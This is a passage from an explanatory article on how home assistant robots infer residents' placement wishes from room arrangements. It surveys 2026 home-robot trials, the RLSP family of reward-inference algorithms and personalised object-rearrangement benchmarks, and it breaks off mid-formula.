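# Home assistant robots inferring occupants' wishes from how homes are arranged

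## Home robots and the idea of reading wishes from a room

A home assistant robot does domestic work, such as cleaning, tidying, fetching or giving reminders, in a place where somebody lives. To do that work well, it needs some idea of what the people there want. Researchers in robotics and machine learning have developed methods that treat the *arrangement* of a home (where its movable things, including furniture, aids and small objects, are at a given moment) as evidence of what the *resident*, the person who lives there, would like. These methods rely on the observation that people mostly put things where they want them. The inference is difficult because there are exceptions, and because a person can have many different reasons for wanting a thing in one spot rather than another.

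Suppose a resident tells a robot to tidy the living room. Most of the room is already tidy, with the books on the shelves and the cushions on the sofa, but things have piled up around one armchair. A walking frame stands at an angle beside the left arm, partly blocking the way to the door. Packets of pills lie on a stool, and a week's post covers the side table, with a telephone on top. The robot has to decide which of these things are out of place.

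Suppose a resident keeps pills, post, a telephone and a walking frame beside a chair. A robot that had learned from thousands of pictures of tidy rooms might move the pills to the bathroom cabinet, the post to a tray, the telephone to its base in the hall and the frame to a wall where nobody will trip over it. The room would look better, but the resident may be unable to get out of the chair without the frame, may take a tablet at noon and may want the telephone close in case of a fall. Researchers on ageing use the term "control centre" for a place, usually around one chair, where a frail person gathers what they need for the day. Clearing it could leave the resident stranded or hurt.

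An object's position may not reflect the resident's wishes. A visitor may have left the post where it is, and the resident may want it gone. Someone has also asked for the room to look different, so a robot that leaves every object in place has ignored the instruction.

### What an instruction leaves out

The instruction "Tidy the living room" doesn't specify which objects to move, where to put them, or how tidy the room should be. A human helper fills these gaps with general knowledge of homes, some familiarity with the household, and an occasional question. A robot can have much of the general knowledge, but knowledge of a particular household is scarce because, as the robotics company Physical Intelligence put it in *π0.5* (2025), "every home is different, with different objects in different places". The company was describing a problem of skill, since a robot that can clear one kitchen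 table may fail at the next. The same variety also makes it hard for a robot to know what to do, even if its physical skills are perfect.

A living room can easily hold a hundred movable things, and a resident would need an evening to tell a robot where each one belongs. The list would soon be out of date. It would also be incomplete, since many people cannot say where they like the scissors to be until they reach for them and find them gone. A resident who has dementia, or whose speech is slow after a stroke, may not be able to dictate the list at all.

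The arrangement of the room seems to offer a way around this. The robot's cameras already capture it, because the robot has to avoid bumping into things. The arrangement is also specific to one household. The robot would have to see this room to learn that this resident has pills on a stool by the armchair, because any general source would put them in a bathroom cabinet. Looking at the room also requires no effort from the resident, which matters most for people with the least energy to spare.

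The arrangement of a home also appeals to people building such a system because it records what people have done. For example, somebody put the telephone on a pile of post, and somebody, perhaps the same person, has since walked past and left it there. If people act on their wishes, an observer can work backwards from what they did to what they wanted. Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), an algorithm from 2019, does this from a single observation of a room. However, the arrangement doesn't show who acted or why.

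### Robots in homes in late 2026

The most common home robot is still the robot vacuum cleaner, which steers around a walking frame and has little need to infer why it was left there. Tens of millions of these vacuums shipped in 2025, compared with roughly 7,000 humanoid robots in industrial and professional service use, according to International Federation of Robotics figures that Hart (2026) cites in *Robot Cleaning Service Gatsby Launches at $150 Per Clean*. Few robots could pick up the frame and move it, and most of those in homes are on trial.

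ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026), an Associated Press story from May, describes a trial with Brenda and Brian Marquis of Durham, New Hampshire, both 59. Brian has dementia and a traumatic brain injury from a 2012 car crash. Brenda, who looks after him, uses a motorised wheelchair. The couple could not find enough home care workers, so Brenda wrote to Momotaz Begum, a robotics professor at the University of New Hampshire, to ask about robotic dogs. They instead received a Stretch 4, which they call Robbie. It is a plain wheeled robot made by Hello Robot, and people in Begum's focus groups likened it to a coat hanger.

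Robbie spends much of the day at a charging station between the kitchen and the bedroom. Several times a day it rolls into the living room and asks Brian whether he wants to exercise. If he agrees, it plays a workout video on its screen. It also prompts him to eat lunch, drink water and take his medication. Much of this work doesn't require a theory of where things belong, because Robbie can ask Brian what he wants. A robot that tidied for the same couple would have a harder job, because in a home where somebody drives a wheelchair, a stretch of floor may be kept clear on purpose with nothing to show that it matters.

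Paid cleaning by humanoid robots also began in 2026. Hart reports that Gatsby, a San Francisco company that sends out other manufacturers' robots, cleaned its first paying customer's apartment on 14 May and charges $150 a visit. At the end of July, another San Francisco company, Tau Robotics, opened a service at $30 an hour. CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* describes a pilot for 1,000 households in which robots vacuum, clean kitchen counters and take out the trash. Each robot costs $50,000 to make. Maxam (2026) reports in *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning* that Tau had extended the service to Los Angeles by early December. Tau usually sends two robots per visit, and customers can book up to three hours at a time, as often as once a week.

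These robots rely on human operators. Tau's chief executive, Alex Koch, said in ABC News' *San Francisco company offers cleaning service using humanoid robots* (2026) that present AI cannot fully control a humanoid, so a person at a central location operates it with AI assistance. Maxam adds that the robot does some tasks by itself, and the operator chooses which ones and steps in for the rest. *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* (Mielnik, 2026) reports that NEO, a humanoid for private buyers, costs $20,000, or $499 a month, and that operators will also steer it at least some of the time at first, which has raised worries about privacy. Its maker, 1X, had promised to get it into homes before the end of the year, and in early November Koetsier (2026), in *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub*, was still calling it "upcoming".

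With remote operation, a person interprets the room instead of the software, though the task is not much easier. An operator who sees the armchair through a robot's cameras knows what a walking frame is for and would probably hesitate before taking it away. But the operator has never met the resident, may be seeing the house for the first time, and must judge from the same stool, pills and post as the software would. The hourly charge also puts some pressure on the operator to work quickly.

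The best data on how well robots manage without an operator come from Figure, an American robot maker, which tested its Helix 2.5 model in September. The company's chief executive, Brett Adcock, wrote on X that it had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and set its robots to work there with no new training (Adcock, 2026). The Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 reported in *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) that the robots succeeded in 237 of 420 attempts, or 56%, in a blind evaluation. A comparison model without the same preliminary training on recordings of human behaviour succeeded in 9%. According to Hart, the success rate was 67% for making beds, 62% for folding towels and 40% for tidying toys.

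The 40% figure for tidying toys is the one relevant to the armchair. In this test, tidying meant putting 13 to 15 toys into a basket. According to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, the testers set out the objects before each attempt, gave no credit for partial results, and counted any human safety intervention as a failure. So the testers had decided in advance what was out of place and where it should go. The figure measures whether a robot can find, grasp and carry things in a strange house. It doesn't measure whether the robot could tell a toy that somebody dropped from one that somebody put there deliberately.

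A planned trial in China comes closer to that question. China Daily's *Robot housekeepers set to enter homes in trial* (2026) reported in June that Hubei Giga World Robot, a company in Wuhan, intended to place 100 humanoids in ordinary households, free of charge, from the third quarter of the year. In the company's promotional video, the family leaves for work and the robot does the laundry, cleans the toilet and straightens a "messy" sofa and tea table. The table was judged messy before filming, but in a real home the robot would have to make that judgement itself, and if the family were out, as in the video, there would be nobody to ask. Ye Yun, the company's vice-president for research, said that when people rearrange the furniture, the robot takes in the new layout and adjusts its work. That claim is about getting around the furniture, not about understanding why the residents moved it.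 The company received more than 2,000 messages, many from people eager to join. One came from a couple, both aged 75, who lived without help and struggled with cooking and cleaning.

Engineers tend to see the state of people's homes as an obstacle. Frandino's October Reuters report, *Can a humanoid robot clean your house*, describes homes as a cluttered, unpredictable environment in which automation has struggled. But a robot that has to work out what a resident wants also gets most of its evidence from that clutter.

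### From a wish to a score

A *placement preference* is a resident's wish about where a given object should be, such as having the telephone within reach of the armchair. To act on that wish, a robot needs it in a form it can calculate with. A common choice is a *reward function*, a rule that scores states of the world by how much a person wants them. The term comes from the study of learning by trial and reward. For example, the rule might give 10 points to a room with the telephone beside the chair and 2 points to the same room with the telephone in the hall. A robot that aims for the highest score will leave the telephone beside the chair and bring it back if somebody moves it. If the rule also scores the positions of the pills, the post and the frame, the robot can add up the scores to compare possible arrangements of the room, then tidy by looking for the highest-scoring arrangement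 it can achieve.

The resident never supplies these numbers. The robot has to estimate them, and a single arrangement is compatible with a great many sets of numbers. Here are three rules that might lie behind the telephone:

1. The telephone should be within reach of wherever the resident is sitting.
2. The telephone should be on that particular side table.
3. Everything should stay where it was this morning.

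The room as it stands scores full marks under all three rules. If the resident moves to the sofa for the afternoon, a robot following the first rule brings the telephone over, while a robot following either of the others leaves it out of reach across the room. If the side table is taken away for repair, the second rule gives no guidance on where to put the telephone. Knowing why the telephone is there would help in choosing between the rules, but observing the unchanged room for longer would not.

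### Reasons for a placement

People put things where they do for many reasons, and most of those relevant to a robot fall under four headings. A fifth covers placements that a robot should not treat as evidence of a wish.

- A placement meets a *need* when the resident could not carry out some everyday activity, or could not do it safely, with the object elsewhere, as with a lamp beside the chair where somebody reads.
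- A placement comes from *habit* when a routine puts the object there and the resident expects to find it there, as with keys in a bowl by the front door.
- A placement is for *display* when the resident wants the object in view, whether for visitors or for the resident's own sake, as with a wedding photograph on a mantelpiece.
- A placement is an *adaptation* when it makes up for an impairment, whether a professional installed the object or the resident improvised, as with a dining chair halfway along a corridor for somebody who cannot walk the whole length without a rest.
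- A placement *expresses no wish* when the object is there for some reason other than the resident's wanting it there, as with a heavy parcel that a courier left in the hall and the resident cannot lift.

The headings overlap. An adaptation nearly always meets a need, but it has a separate heading because it so often looks wrong to somebody without the impairment. Most people would think a dining chair in a corridor was in the wrong room, for example. The reason for an object's position can also change while the object stays where it is. A resident who moves the telephone to the armchair while their hip heals may keep it there out of habit long afterwards.

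The telephone could belong under any of the five. It may be by the chair because the resident has to be able to ring for help, or because a sister calls every evening at seven. It may be a handsome old instrument that the resident likes people to notice. It may have been moved from the hall when the walk there became too much, or a carer may have put it down during a visit and forgotten it. A photograph of the room would be the same in every case, but the right action would differ. Moving a telephone that a carer forgot would be a small kindness, but it would be a serious mistake if the resident depended on having it there in an emergency, even if the resident did not discover the change for weeks.

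A robot that has been in the house for a month can infer somewhat more about the occupant's wishes than one that arrived this morning. If the occupant returns the telephone to the same table every evening, its position is probably not an accident. But the robot still cannot tell whether the reason is the sister's call, the bad hip or the fear of a fall, since any of these would lead the occupant to keep putting it there.

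## How a wish can be computed from the state a room is in

A robot that sees a telephone beside an armchair cannot be sure why it is there, but it can calculate how much likelier the telephone's position makes some wishes than others. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) introduced the idea that a robot could learn what people want from the state in which they have left things. The paper's algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), does this from a single look at a room.

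RLSP is a variant of *inverse reinforcement learning*, which means estimating a person's reward function from what the person did. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) quotes a passage from Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell saying that a reward function often describes behaviour more compactly than a list of actions would. A reward function also carries over to new situations. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, gives the example of a robot that has to drive across a city as fast as possible. A robot that only copies an expert's turns can fail at an intersection the expert never visited, but one that has inferred the expert's goal can still choose a turn there.

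The usual methods for inferring a person's wishes need someone to demonstrate the task. A robot new to a home has seen no demonstrations, so it has to infer wishes from the state of the room.

### The argument

The case for learning from the room alone has three premises:

1. People were acting in the home before the robot arrived.
2. They acted roughly in line with their wishes.
3. If their wishes had been different, they would probably have left the home in a different state.

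If all three hold, the state of the home carries information about the wishes. Shah and colleagues give the example of Alice, who tells a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase in its path. Most of the ways Alice could have moved about the room would have broken the vase, so since it is intact, she was probably taking care not to break it. People tend to leave such wishes out of their instructions because the wishes are already satisfied. For example, someone whose walking frame has always been next to the chair is unlikely to think to tell a new cleaner to keep it there.

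The third premise limits what a robot can learn. In the same illustration, Alice's opinion of carpets doesn't affect the state in which the robot finds the room, so the robot can't infer that opinion from the room. The paper describes the state as "already optimized for what humans want", which is a stronger claim than its argument requires. A half-unpacked living room is far from what anybody wants, but it is still evidence of the occupants' wishes if it would be more likely under one set of wishes than under another.

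People make this kind of inference all the time. The review *Traces of Our Past* (Jara-Ettinger and Schachner, 2024) describes experiments in which people reconstructed a sequence of actions from a small pile of cookie crumbs or an arrangement of blocks. *Social inferences from physical evidence via Bayesian event reconstruction* (Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger) presents a model that predicts such judgements by inferring which goals would have led somebody to leave those traces. People usually take order as a sign that somebody created it, but this tendency disappears, and can even reverse, when gravity or another natural force could have produced the order. For example, a row of pencils along the bottom edge of a sloping desk is weak evidence about their owner, because the pencils probably rolled there.

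### The algorithm, step by step

RLSP begins with a list of *features*, which are the things about a room that might matter to somebody. Write s for the state of the room and f(s) for the list of feature values in that state. One feature might be 1 if the telephone is within reach of the armchair and 0 if it isn't, and another might be the number of objects on the floor. The reward is a weighted sum of the features:

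r(s; θ) = θ₁f₁(s) + θ₂f₂(s) + …

θ (theta) is the list of weights. If having the telephone in reach has a weight of 8 and each object on the floor has a weight of −1, a room with the telephone in reach and three objects on the floor scores 5. The features are fixed in advance, so finding out what Alice wants means finding θ.

Next comes a model of how Alice behaves. In state s she takes action a with a probability that depends on Q(s, a; θ), the total reward she can expect from then on if she begins with that action:

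π(a | s, θ) ∝ exp(Q(s, a; θ))

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". An action worth 1 point more than another is about 2.7 times as likely, and an action worth 5 points more is about 148 times as likely. Alice chooses almost at random when two actions are worth nearly the same, and almost always chooses the better one when the difference is large. Researchers call such a person "Boltzmann-rational", or noisily rational. This randomness matters in a home because without it, a single cup left in the wrong place would rule out the correct θ.

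The algorithm then needs the probability of a whole history. Suppose Alice has been acting for T steps. Write τ (tau) for one possible history, meaning a starting state followed by alternating actions and states, ending in s₀, the room as the robot finds it. Its probability is

p(τ | θ) = p(starting state) × the product, over all steps, of π(a | s, θ) × D(s′ | s, a)

where D(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the world moves to state s′ after action a in state s. D covers everything that isn't Alice's decision, such as the fact that a vase breaks when somebody walks into it.

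The robot saw none of this history. It knows only s₀, so it adds up the probabilities of all the histories that could have led there:

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(τ | θ), over every τ that ends in s₀

This sum is what "simulating the past" refers to. It gives the probability that somebody with the weights θ would have left the room in this state. RLSP chooses the θ that makes the probability as large as possible:

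θ* = argmax ln p(s₀ | θ)

"Argmax" means "the value that maximises", and taking the logarithm (ln) makes the arithmetic easier without changing the answer. To find θ*, the algorithm starts from a guess. For each possible history, it calculates how the weights should shift to make that history more likely. It averages these shifts, giving more influence to histories that are more probable given s₀ and the current guess, then adjusts θ and repeats. In their tests, Shah and colleagues also included a prior that favours weights near zero, so that a feature gets a large weight only if the state of the room provides evidence for one.

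The output is a single best guess, with no indication of how sure the robot should be. The paper also describes a version that returns a range of plausible weights, and notes that this could show the robot which features to ask Alice about. That version was slower and noisier, and the paper does not develop it further.

### Tests in miniature rooms

Shah and colleagues tried RLSP in gridworlds, which are simulated floors made of squares on which a figure moves one square at a time. In most of the tests the robot had an instruction that left out something Alice cared about. The authors compared RLSP with three alternatives: a robot that follows the instruction and nothing else, a robot that pays a penalty for any change to the observed features, and a robot that pays a penalty for making states of the room harder to reach. These are the results when the robot knew where Alice had started:

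| Test | Instruction only | Penalty for any change | Penalty for lost options | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase in the way | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apples | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Batteries, full instruction | Succeeds | Only if the penalty is small | Only if the penalty is small | Succeeds |
| Batteries, partial instruction | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
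| Far-away vase | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

In the toy train test, a train runs around a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. A robot penalized for any change steps on the train immediately, because a broken train stays where it is. RLSP puts a negative weight on breaking the train and no weight on its position, since the train would have moved whatever Alice wanted.

In the apple test, the robot gets no instructions. It finds two apples in a basket near some trees, and the basket was empty when Alice began. RLSP gives apples in the basket a positive weight, so the robot keeps picking. This is closer to a tidying robot's job than the vase test is, because the robot continues what Alice was doing instead of only avoiding damage.

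In the battery test, the train stops if it runs for ten steps without a new battery. One of the two original spare batteries is left. RLSP correctly infers that Alice wants the train to run. It also wrongly infers that she dislikes batteries, because using up batteries to run the train leaves the room in nearly the same state as getting rid of them. The mistake does no harm in the test. In a home, a packet of painkillers that loses two tablets a day would fit either a resident who wants less pain or one who wants fewer tablets. The three rules for the telephone had the same ambiguity, which *Principles of Robot Autonomy* describes as inherent in inverse reinforcement learning.

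RLSP fails the far-away vase test. Alice starts in a corner, and her shortest route goes nowhere near the vase. She would have left it intact whether she cared about it or not, so RLSP gives it a weight near zero and the robot walks through it. Both penalty methods avoid the vase, because neither depends on what Alice did. The same reasoning would apply to a china bowl on a shelf that a resident in a wheelchair cannot reach. The resident never had the chance to break the bowl, so the robot could not conclude from its years of survival that the resident is fond of it.

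RLSP passes this test if the robot does not know where Alice started. When the robot treats every starting state as equally likely, some of the histories it considers take her past the vase, although she never actually went that way. In those histories she must have walked round the vase on purpose, so the robot protects it. The uniform assumption also worked in the paper's other tests, though it made some of the inferred weights smaller.

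### How long the history was

The robot also has to assume a value for T, how long Alice has been acting. When Shah and colleagues varied T, the robot performed worse if the value was too low, because one or two actions could serve many different goals and the robot stayed unsure which of them Alice had.

When the history was too long, the robot still learned what to avoid but got worse at learning what to do. It still learned what to avoid because a vase that has survived for a long time is stronger evidence of care. For example, if a person who doesn't care about a vase had a 10% chance of breaking it on any given day, the vase would have a 90% chance of surviving one day but only about a 4% chance of surviving thirty. Learning what to do got harder because two apples in a basket after a few steps suggest that somebody wants apples, while the same two after a hundred steps suggest that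 somebody could have picked many more and didn't bother.

Residents' histories vary widely in length. If someone who moved into a flat two weeks ago has hung only two pictures, a robot that assumed ten years of residence would conclude that they hardly care for pictures. In the gridworlds, a wrong value for T, the assumed length of the history, at worst left the robot performing about as well as it would have with the instruction alone. According to the paper, this may not hold outside gridworlds, because real people make long plans and a robot may see a room when a plan is only half finished.

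### What the authors left unsolved

RLSP needs D, the rules by which the world changes. A robot cannot learn these rules from one look, and without them it cannot tell whether a person or something else caused a given feature of the room. Someone must also write the list of features by hand. The version Shah and colleagues tested works through every possible state, which is feasible for a small grid but not for a living room, where a hundred movable things that could each be in ten places have 10¹⁰⁰ possible arrangements.

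The method also has a built-in pull towards the status quo. RLSP looks for the wishes that best explain the room as it stands, so the resulting reward function is very likely to give that room the top score. A robot that followed it and had the option of doing nothing would do nothing. Shah and colleagues therefore add the instruction back in:

θ_final = θ_Alice + λ θ_spec

θ_Alice is what the robot inferred from the room, θ_spec is the reward that the instruction specifies, and λ (lambda) sets how much the instruction counts. If λ is too small, a robot told to tidy the living room leaves the week's post on the side table. If λ is too large, it tidies away the pills as well. The authors could tune λ because they had written Alice's true reward function themselves and could check the robot's performance against it. No such check exists in a home. They suggest that adding the two together may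 be the wrong approach, and that a robot might do better to tell Alice about the conflict and ask.

### After 2019

*Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) addresses two of these limits. Its algorithm, Deep RLSP, learns its own features from recorded interactions with the environment and avoids going through every history. Starting from the observed state, one neural network predicts the last action and another predicts the state before it, and these steps repeat to build a path into the past. The algorithm then simulates a person acting on the current estimate of θ, starting from the reconstructed past, and compares the features along the two paths. If the room contains an intact vase but the current estimate implies that the person wants it broken, the backward path has an intact vase and the forward path ends with a broken one. The algorithm adjusts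 θ to reduce the difference.

Tests of Deep RLSP used simulated bodies in a physics program. From a single state, it taught a running figure called the half-cheetah to balance on its front leg, though the figure sometimes fell over. A much simpler rule, which rewarded any state for resembling the observed one, was far less successful at this. But when the task was to run backwards, the simple rule scored 12,443 from one state and Deep RLSP scored 5,730. A policy trained on the true reward scored 13,361. Simulating the past therefore helped on some tasks and hurt on others, and it isn't clear whether it would help in a living room. The observed state in these tests also included the speed of every joint, which reveals a lot about what the body was doing, while a room at rest provides no such information.

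Reconstructing histories also takes less computation than it used to. In *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past*, Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied how to guess a figure's goal from one snapshot of it on the way there. An earlier method generated complete journeys and discarded those that missed the observed position, which took more than 300,000 samples per goal on a grid of 49 squares. Chandra and colleagues needed ten samples because they traced journeys backwards from the snapshot, a technique borrowed from software that renders images by following light from the camera back to the lamp. But their snapshots show somebody in the middle of a task, whereas a tidying robot usually sees what is left after many tasks by several people.

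*Abductive Action Inference* (Tan, Yeo and colleagues, 2022) measured how much of the past can be recovered from a picture of a real home. People and models saw one frame from a video of somebody at home and had to pick out, from a list of 157 actions, what that person had done so far. People recovered 81% of the actions. The best model recovered 61% within its top ten guesses when it had correct labels for everything in the picture, and 44% when software had to detect the objects. Those models are several generations old, so their scores are a poor guide to what a robot could do now. The human score is more informative. People missed about a fifth of the actions even though the person was in the picture and the whole history fitted into one video.

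Recent systems use general-purpose AI models to supply what people had to write by hand for RLSP. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models for Grounded Theory-of-Mind Reasoning On-The-Fly* (2025) presents LIRAS, which builds a model of the environment and the person for each new problem, then infers wishes from behaviour much as RLSP does. It still works on grids, and it takes a series of images as input. *Inferring the Unspoken* (2025) gives a robot a few recordings of earlier behaviour along with the present scene and a vague request such as "Prepare an apple", so the robot doesn't have to rely on the scene alone.

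Other work doesn't simulate the past. In *Multimodal Large Language Models for Real-Time Situated Reasoning* (2026), researchers connected GPT-4o to a vacuum robot in a living room and had it decide from camera images whether to start cleaning. They report that it was broadly successful at working out what people were doing and at weighing cleanliness against consideration for them. Such systems can handle a real room, which RLSP cannot, but nobody can look up which history of the room they assumed. By contrast, when RLSP gets a wish wrong, an engineer can trace the error to a value of T or a missing feature.

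### The arrangement as a choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, put the same inference into a more general form. They treat almost anything a person does around a robot as a choice from a set of options, including options the person never consciously considered. Their example from the home is a pair of shoes lined up at the entrance. Somebody made the effort to line them up and could have left them lying anywhere. The probability of choosing option c is

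P(c | r, C) = exp(β r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β r(ψ(c′))), summed over every option c′ in C

C is the set of options and r is the person's reward function. ψ (psi) is a "grounding function", which translates an option into a course of events that r can score. β (beta) describes how closely the person's choices follow their wishes. When β is zero, they choose at random, and when it is large, they nearly always choose the option that r scores highest.

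When the evidence is a room, C is the set of states the room could have been in, and ψ maps each state to the histories that end in it. The result differs slightly from RLSP, which adds up the probabilities of the histories. Jeon and colleagues instead average the rewards of the histories and then compare that average with the averages for other states.

This form is useful because the engineer has to specify which options the resident had. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot assumes a resident could have put the telephone on any of ten surfaces. A resident who didn't care where it went would have picked the table by the armchair one time in ten, and one who badly wanted it there would always have picked that table. Finding the telephone there favours the wish by ten to one. If the telephone's cord reaches only two of the surfaces, the same observation favours the wish by two to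 one. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that because nobody observes an implicit set of options, the robot may assume the wrong set and infer a worse reward function.

The formula also lets a robot combine different kinds of evidence, such as an arrangement, a spoken request and the resident taking the telephone out of the robot's gripper. The robot multiplies their probabilities. This is correct only if the pieces of evidence are independent given the reward function, and in a home they often aren't.

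### An invented example: the low mug

All the numbers in this example are made up. A robot finds a mug on a low surface and considers whether the resident is unable to reach any higher. Before it sees the mug, it puts the probability of this at 0.05. If the resident cannot reach higher, the chance of finding a given mug low down is 0.9. If the resident can, the chance is 0.2, since plenty of people leave mugs on coffee tables. By Bayes' rule, the updated probability is

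(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.2) = 0.045 / 0.235 ≈ 0.19

The mug has almost quadrupled the probability that the resident cannot reach higher, but the robot should still treat it as about four times as likely that they can.

Now suppose the robot finds six everyday objects, all of them low, and treats each as a separate piece of evidence. Each one multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5. The probability is 0.52 after two objects, 0.83 after three, and about 0.998 after six, which would leave the robot little reason to ask anyone.

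The calculation assumes that somebody chose each object's place separately. Suppose instead that a carer unpacked everything in one afternoon when the resident moved in. If the carer used the low shelves because the boxes were next to them, all six objects would be low whether or not the resident could reach higher, and the probability should stay at 0.05. If the carer first asked what the resident could reach and then chose one height for everything, the six objects reflect one decision, and the probability should be 0.19.

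Even a small chance that the carer placed all the objects can change the robot's conclusion. Suppose the robot assigns a 10% chance to one person having set the height of all six objects with a single decision, using the same 0.9 and 0.2 as before, and a 90% chance to separate decisions. The chance of six low objects is then about 0.57 if the resident cannot reach higher and 0.02 if the resident can. The updated probability that the resident cannot reach higher is 0.60, compared with 0.998 in the simple calculation.

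More objects of the same kind would not fix this. With sixty low objects and no exceptions, the probability drops back to 0.19. If somebody had placed each object separately, a few would be up high even in the home of a resident who cannot reach them, so the lack of exceptions suggests a single decision to put everything low. A different kind of evidence would help more, such as a mug that the resident has used, washed and put back since the carer left.

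### What has to be true of a home

An inference like this works only if the resident could have changed the arrangement. RLSP can in principle account for obstacles, because D can include the fact that a wardrobe is too heavy for one person to move. But somebody has to supply that fact, along with the resident's strength, reach and balance, and any rule in the lease against drilling into walls. A robot that leaves these out will conclude that the resident likes whatever they have had to put up with.

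The resident must also have had the time and energy to act. Lindner and colleagues give the example of Bob, whose room is a mess because he is too busy to clean it, and they concede that the room would be a poor guide to how clean he wants it. Illness has the same effect and can last much longer. The robot would need to know how much time and effort each action takes the resident. A newspaper left on the floor is better evidence that the resident doesn't mind it there if picking it up takes a second than if it takes a painful minute.

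Both versions of RLSP assume that one person produced the room. Lindner and colleagues point out that many people act in any realistic environment and constrain one another, and they expect that this will require new algorithms. In the living room of Brian and Brenda Marquis, the New Hampshire couple with the Stretch robot, a chair well back from the doorway may be there to let Brenda's wheelchair through, because Brian likes it there, or because a care worker pushed it there. A single θ for the household would mix these three explanations together.

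Finally, the resident's reasons have to be among the features that the robot can represent. Deep RLSP can estimate from a single state how much weight each feature deserves, but it has to learn the features themselves beforehand from other data. According to the Deep RLSP paper, an algorithm that built its features from the observed state alone might learn to reward that exact state. *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go* (Meng and Carreno-Medrano, 2025) proposes four features that people can understand, which are whether an object fits the space, whether it is handy if used often, whether it stands with related things, and whether it is where most people would expect it. A planner using participants' own ratings of these features produced arrangements close to the ones the participants made. A walking frame at an angle beside an armchair would score well on handiness and badly on what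 most people expect. None of the four features represents the fact that the resident cannot stand up without the frame, so a robot limited to them could move it to make the room neater.

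## How tidying robots learn where things belong, and how often they are right

Most tidying robots look for patterns in where a person has put things before, rather than reconstructing the past as RLSP does. They then use those patterns to decide where an object should go. Researchers call this task *personalised rearrangement*, because the right place depends on the person as well as the object.

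*Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* (Ramachandruni and Chernova, 2025) gives a definition of the task that later work has built on. The robot has a list of surfaces, such as pantry shelves, and some objects to put away. An arrangement is a list of pairs, each an object and the surface it is on. The robot has to add the missing pairs so that the result matches the arrangement the user would have made.

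The robot can use both the user's earlier arrangements and whatever is already on the shelves. In the paper's example, a user has kept the peanut butter on different shelves before, so the earlier arrangements leave several possible shelves. Today the bread is on the bottom left shelf, and this user likes to keep sandwich ingredients together, so the peanut butter should go there too. If the shelves were empty, the robot would have only the earlier arrangements.

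Neither source of evidence includes the user's reasons, so a robot can do well at this task without information about why the telephone is by the armchair.

Early methods mostly relied on one source of evidence. In the 2010s researchers borrowed collaborative filtering from online shops, which use it to predict what a customer will like from similar customers' choices. Their robots used other people's groupings to predict whether a person would keep two objects together. NeatNet, the subject of *My House, My Rules* (2021), compressed a user's arrangements into a short list of numbers representing a tidying style. Users gave its arrangements of a new scene an average score of 9.65, compared with 5.88 for arrangements based on a randomly chosen user. TidyBot (2023) had a language model turn example placements into rules, such as putting shirts on the sofa and other clothes in the closet. *ConSOR*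 (Ramachandruni, Zuo and Chernova, 2023) used only the objects already in the scene and argued that a partly arranged home provides enough context. APRICOT (2024), built specifically for organising a fridge, combined example placements with the objects already in the scene and asked the user about anything still ambiguous.

### Scores on pantries, fridges and shelves

To compare these methods, Ramachandruni and Chernova built a benchmark called PARSEC. They hired online workers and kept the data from 72 of them. Each worker used a screen to arrange six sets of objects in one piece of furniture. There were 15 versions of the furniture, each a kitchen pantry, bathroom cabinet, bedroom dresser, fridge or display shelf. This produced 432 arrangements covering 93 kinds of object.

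In each test, one of a worker's six arrangements is the answer and the other five are the history. The researchers remove some or all of the objects from the answer, and the method has to put them back. *Placement accuracy* is the share of the removed objects that the method puts on the surface the worker chose. In June, Collin and Ayub (2026) added a system called APOLLO to the comparison in *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance*.

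| Method | Evidence it uses | Placement accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| APOLLO | Both | 0.61 |
| ContextSortLM | Both | 0.59 |
| APRICOT, without its questions | Both | 0.53 |
| TidyBot, with one random earlier arrangement | Earlier arrangements | 0.44 |
| ConSOR | Objects in the scene | 0.31 |
| Collaborative filtering | Earlier arrangements | 0.28 |

ContextSortLM is Ramachandruni and Chernova's own method. A language model writes rules for each earlier arrangement, then merges them into one set that can list several acceptable places for the same object. NeatNet is missing from the table because it cannot handle furniture it was not trained on. It scored 0.28 on furniture it was trained on, probably because PARSEC provided little data for each piece.

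A score of 0.61 means that about four objects in ten end up somewhere other than where the user put them. Some of those placements would be fine with the user, because the workers themselves often put the same kind of object in different places. Ramachandruni and Chernova also showed 108 people a user's earlier arrangements and asked them to judge new ones made by four of the methods. For furniture with several kinds of surface, 61% of raters thought ContextSortLM's arrangement matched the user's preferences perfectly, compared with 38% for grids of identical shelves. For the grids, 27% thought none of the four arrangements matched perfectly. Raters accepted most differences, but they objected when a method put irrelevant things in an easy-to-reach spot or in a place with a special purpose, such as the vegetable drawer.

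The raters did not know the user, so they could judge only whether an arrangement fitted a visible pattern. The accuracy score is also flawed because it counts every object equally, so misplacing a vase lowers it as much as misplacing an inhaler.

### How APOLLO chooses a surface

APOLLO uses a small model called PEM, which runs on an ordinary processor, to guess where each object belongs. When PEM is unsure, a language model takes over. Large language models are slow and expensive to run, and many run on a company's servers, so using one can mean sending details of the home to that company.

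PEM represents each object and each surface as an *embedding*, a list of 32 numbers. It learns these numbers from scratch for each user in each environment, using only that user's earlier arrangements. For practice, the program removes up to six objects from an earlier arrangement and adjusts the numbers so that PEM becomes more likely to put them back in the same places. The score for putting object x on surface s is

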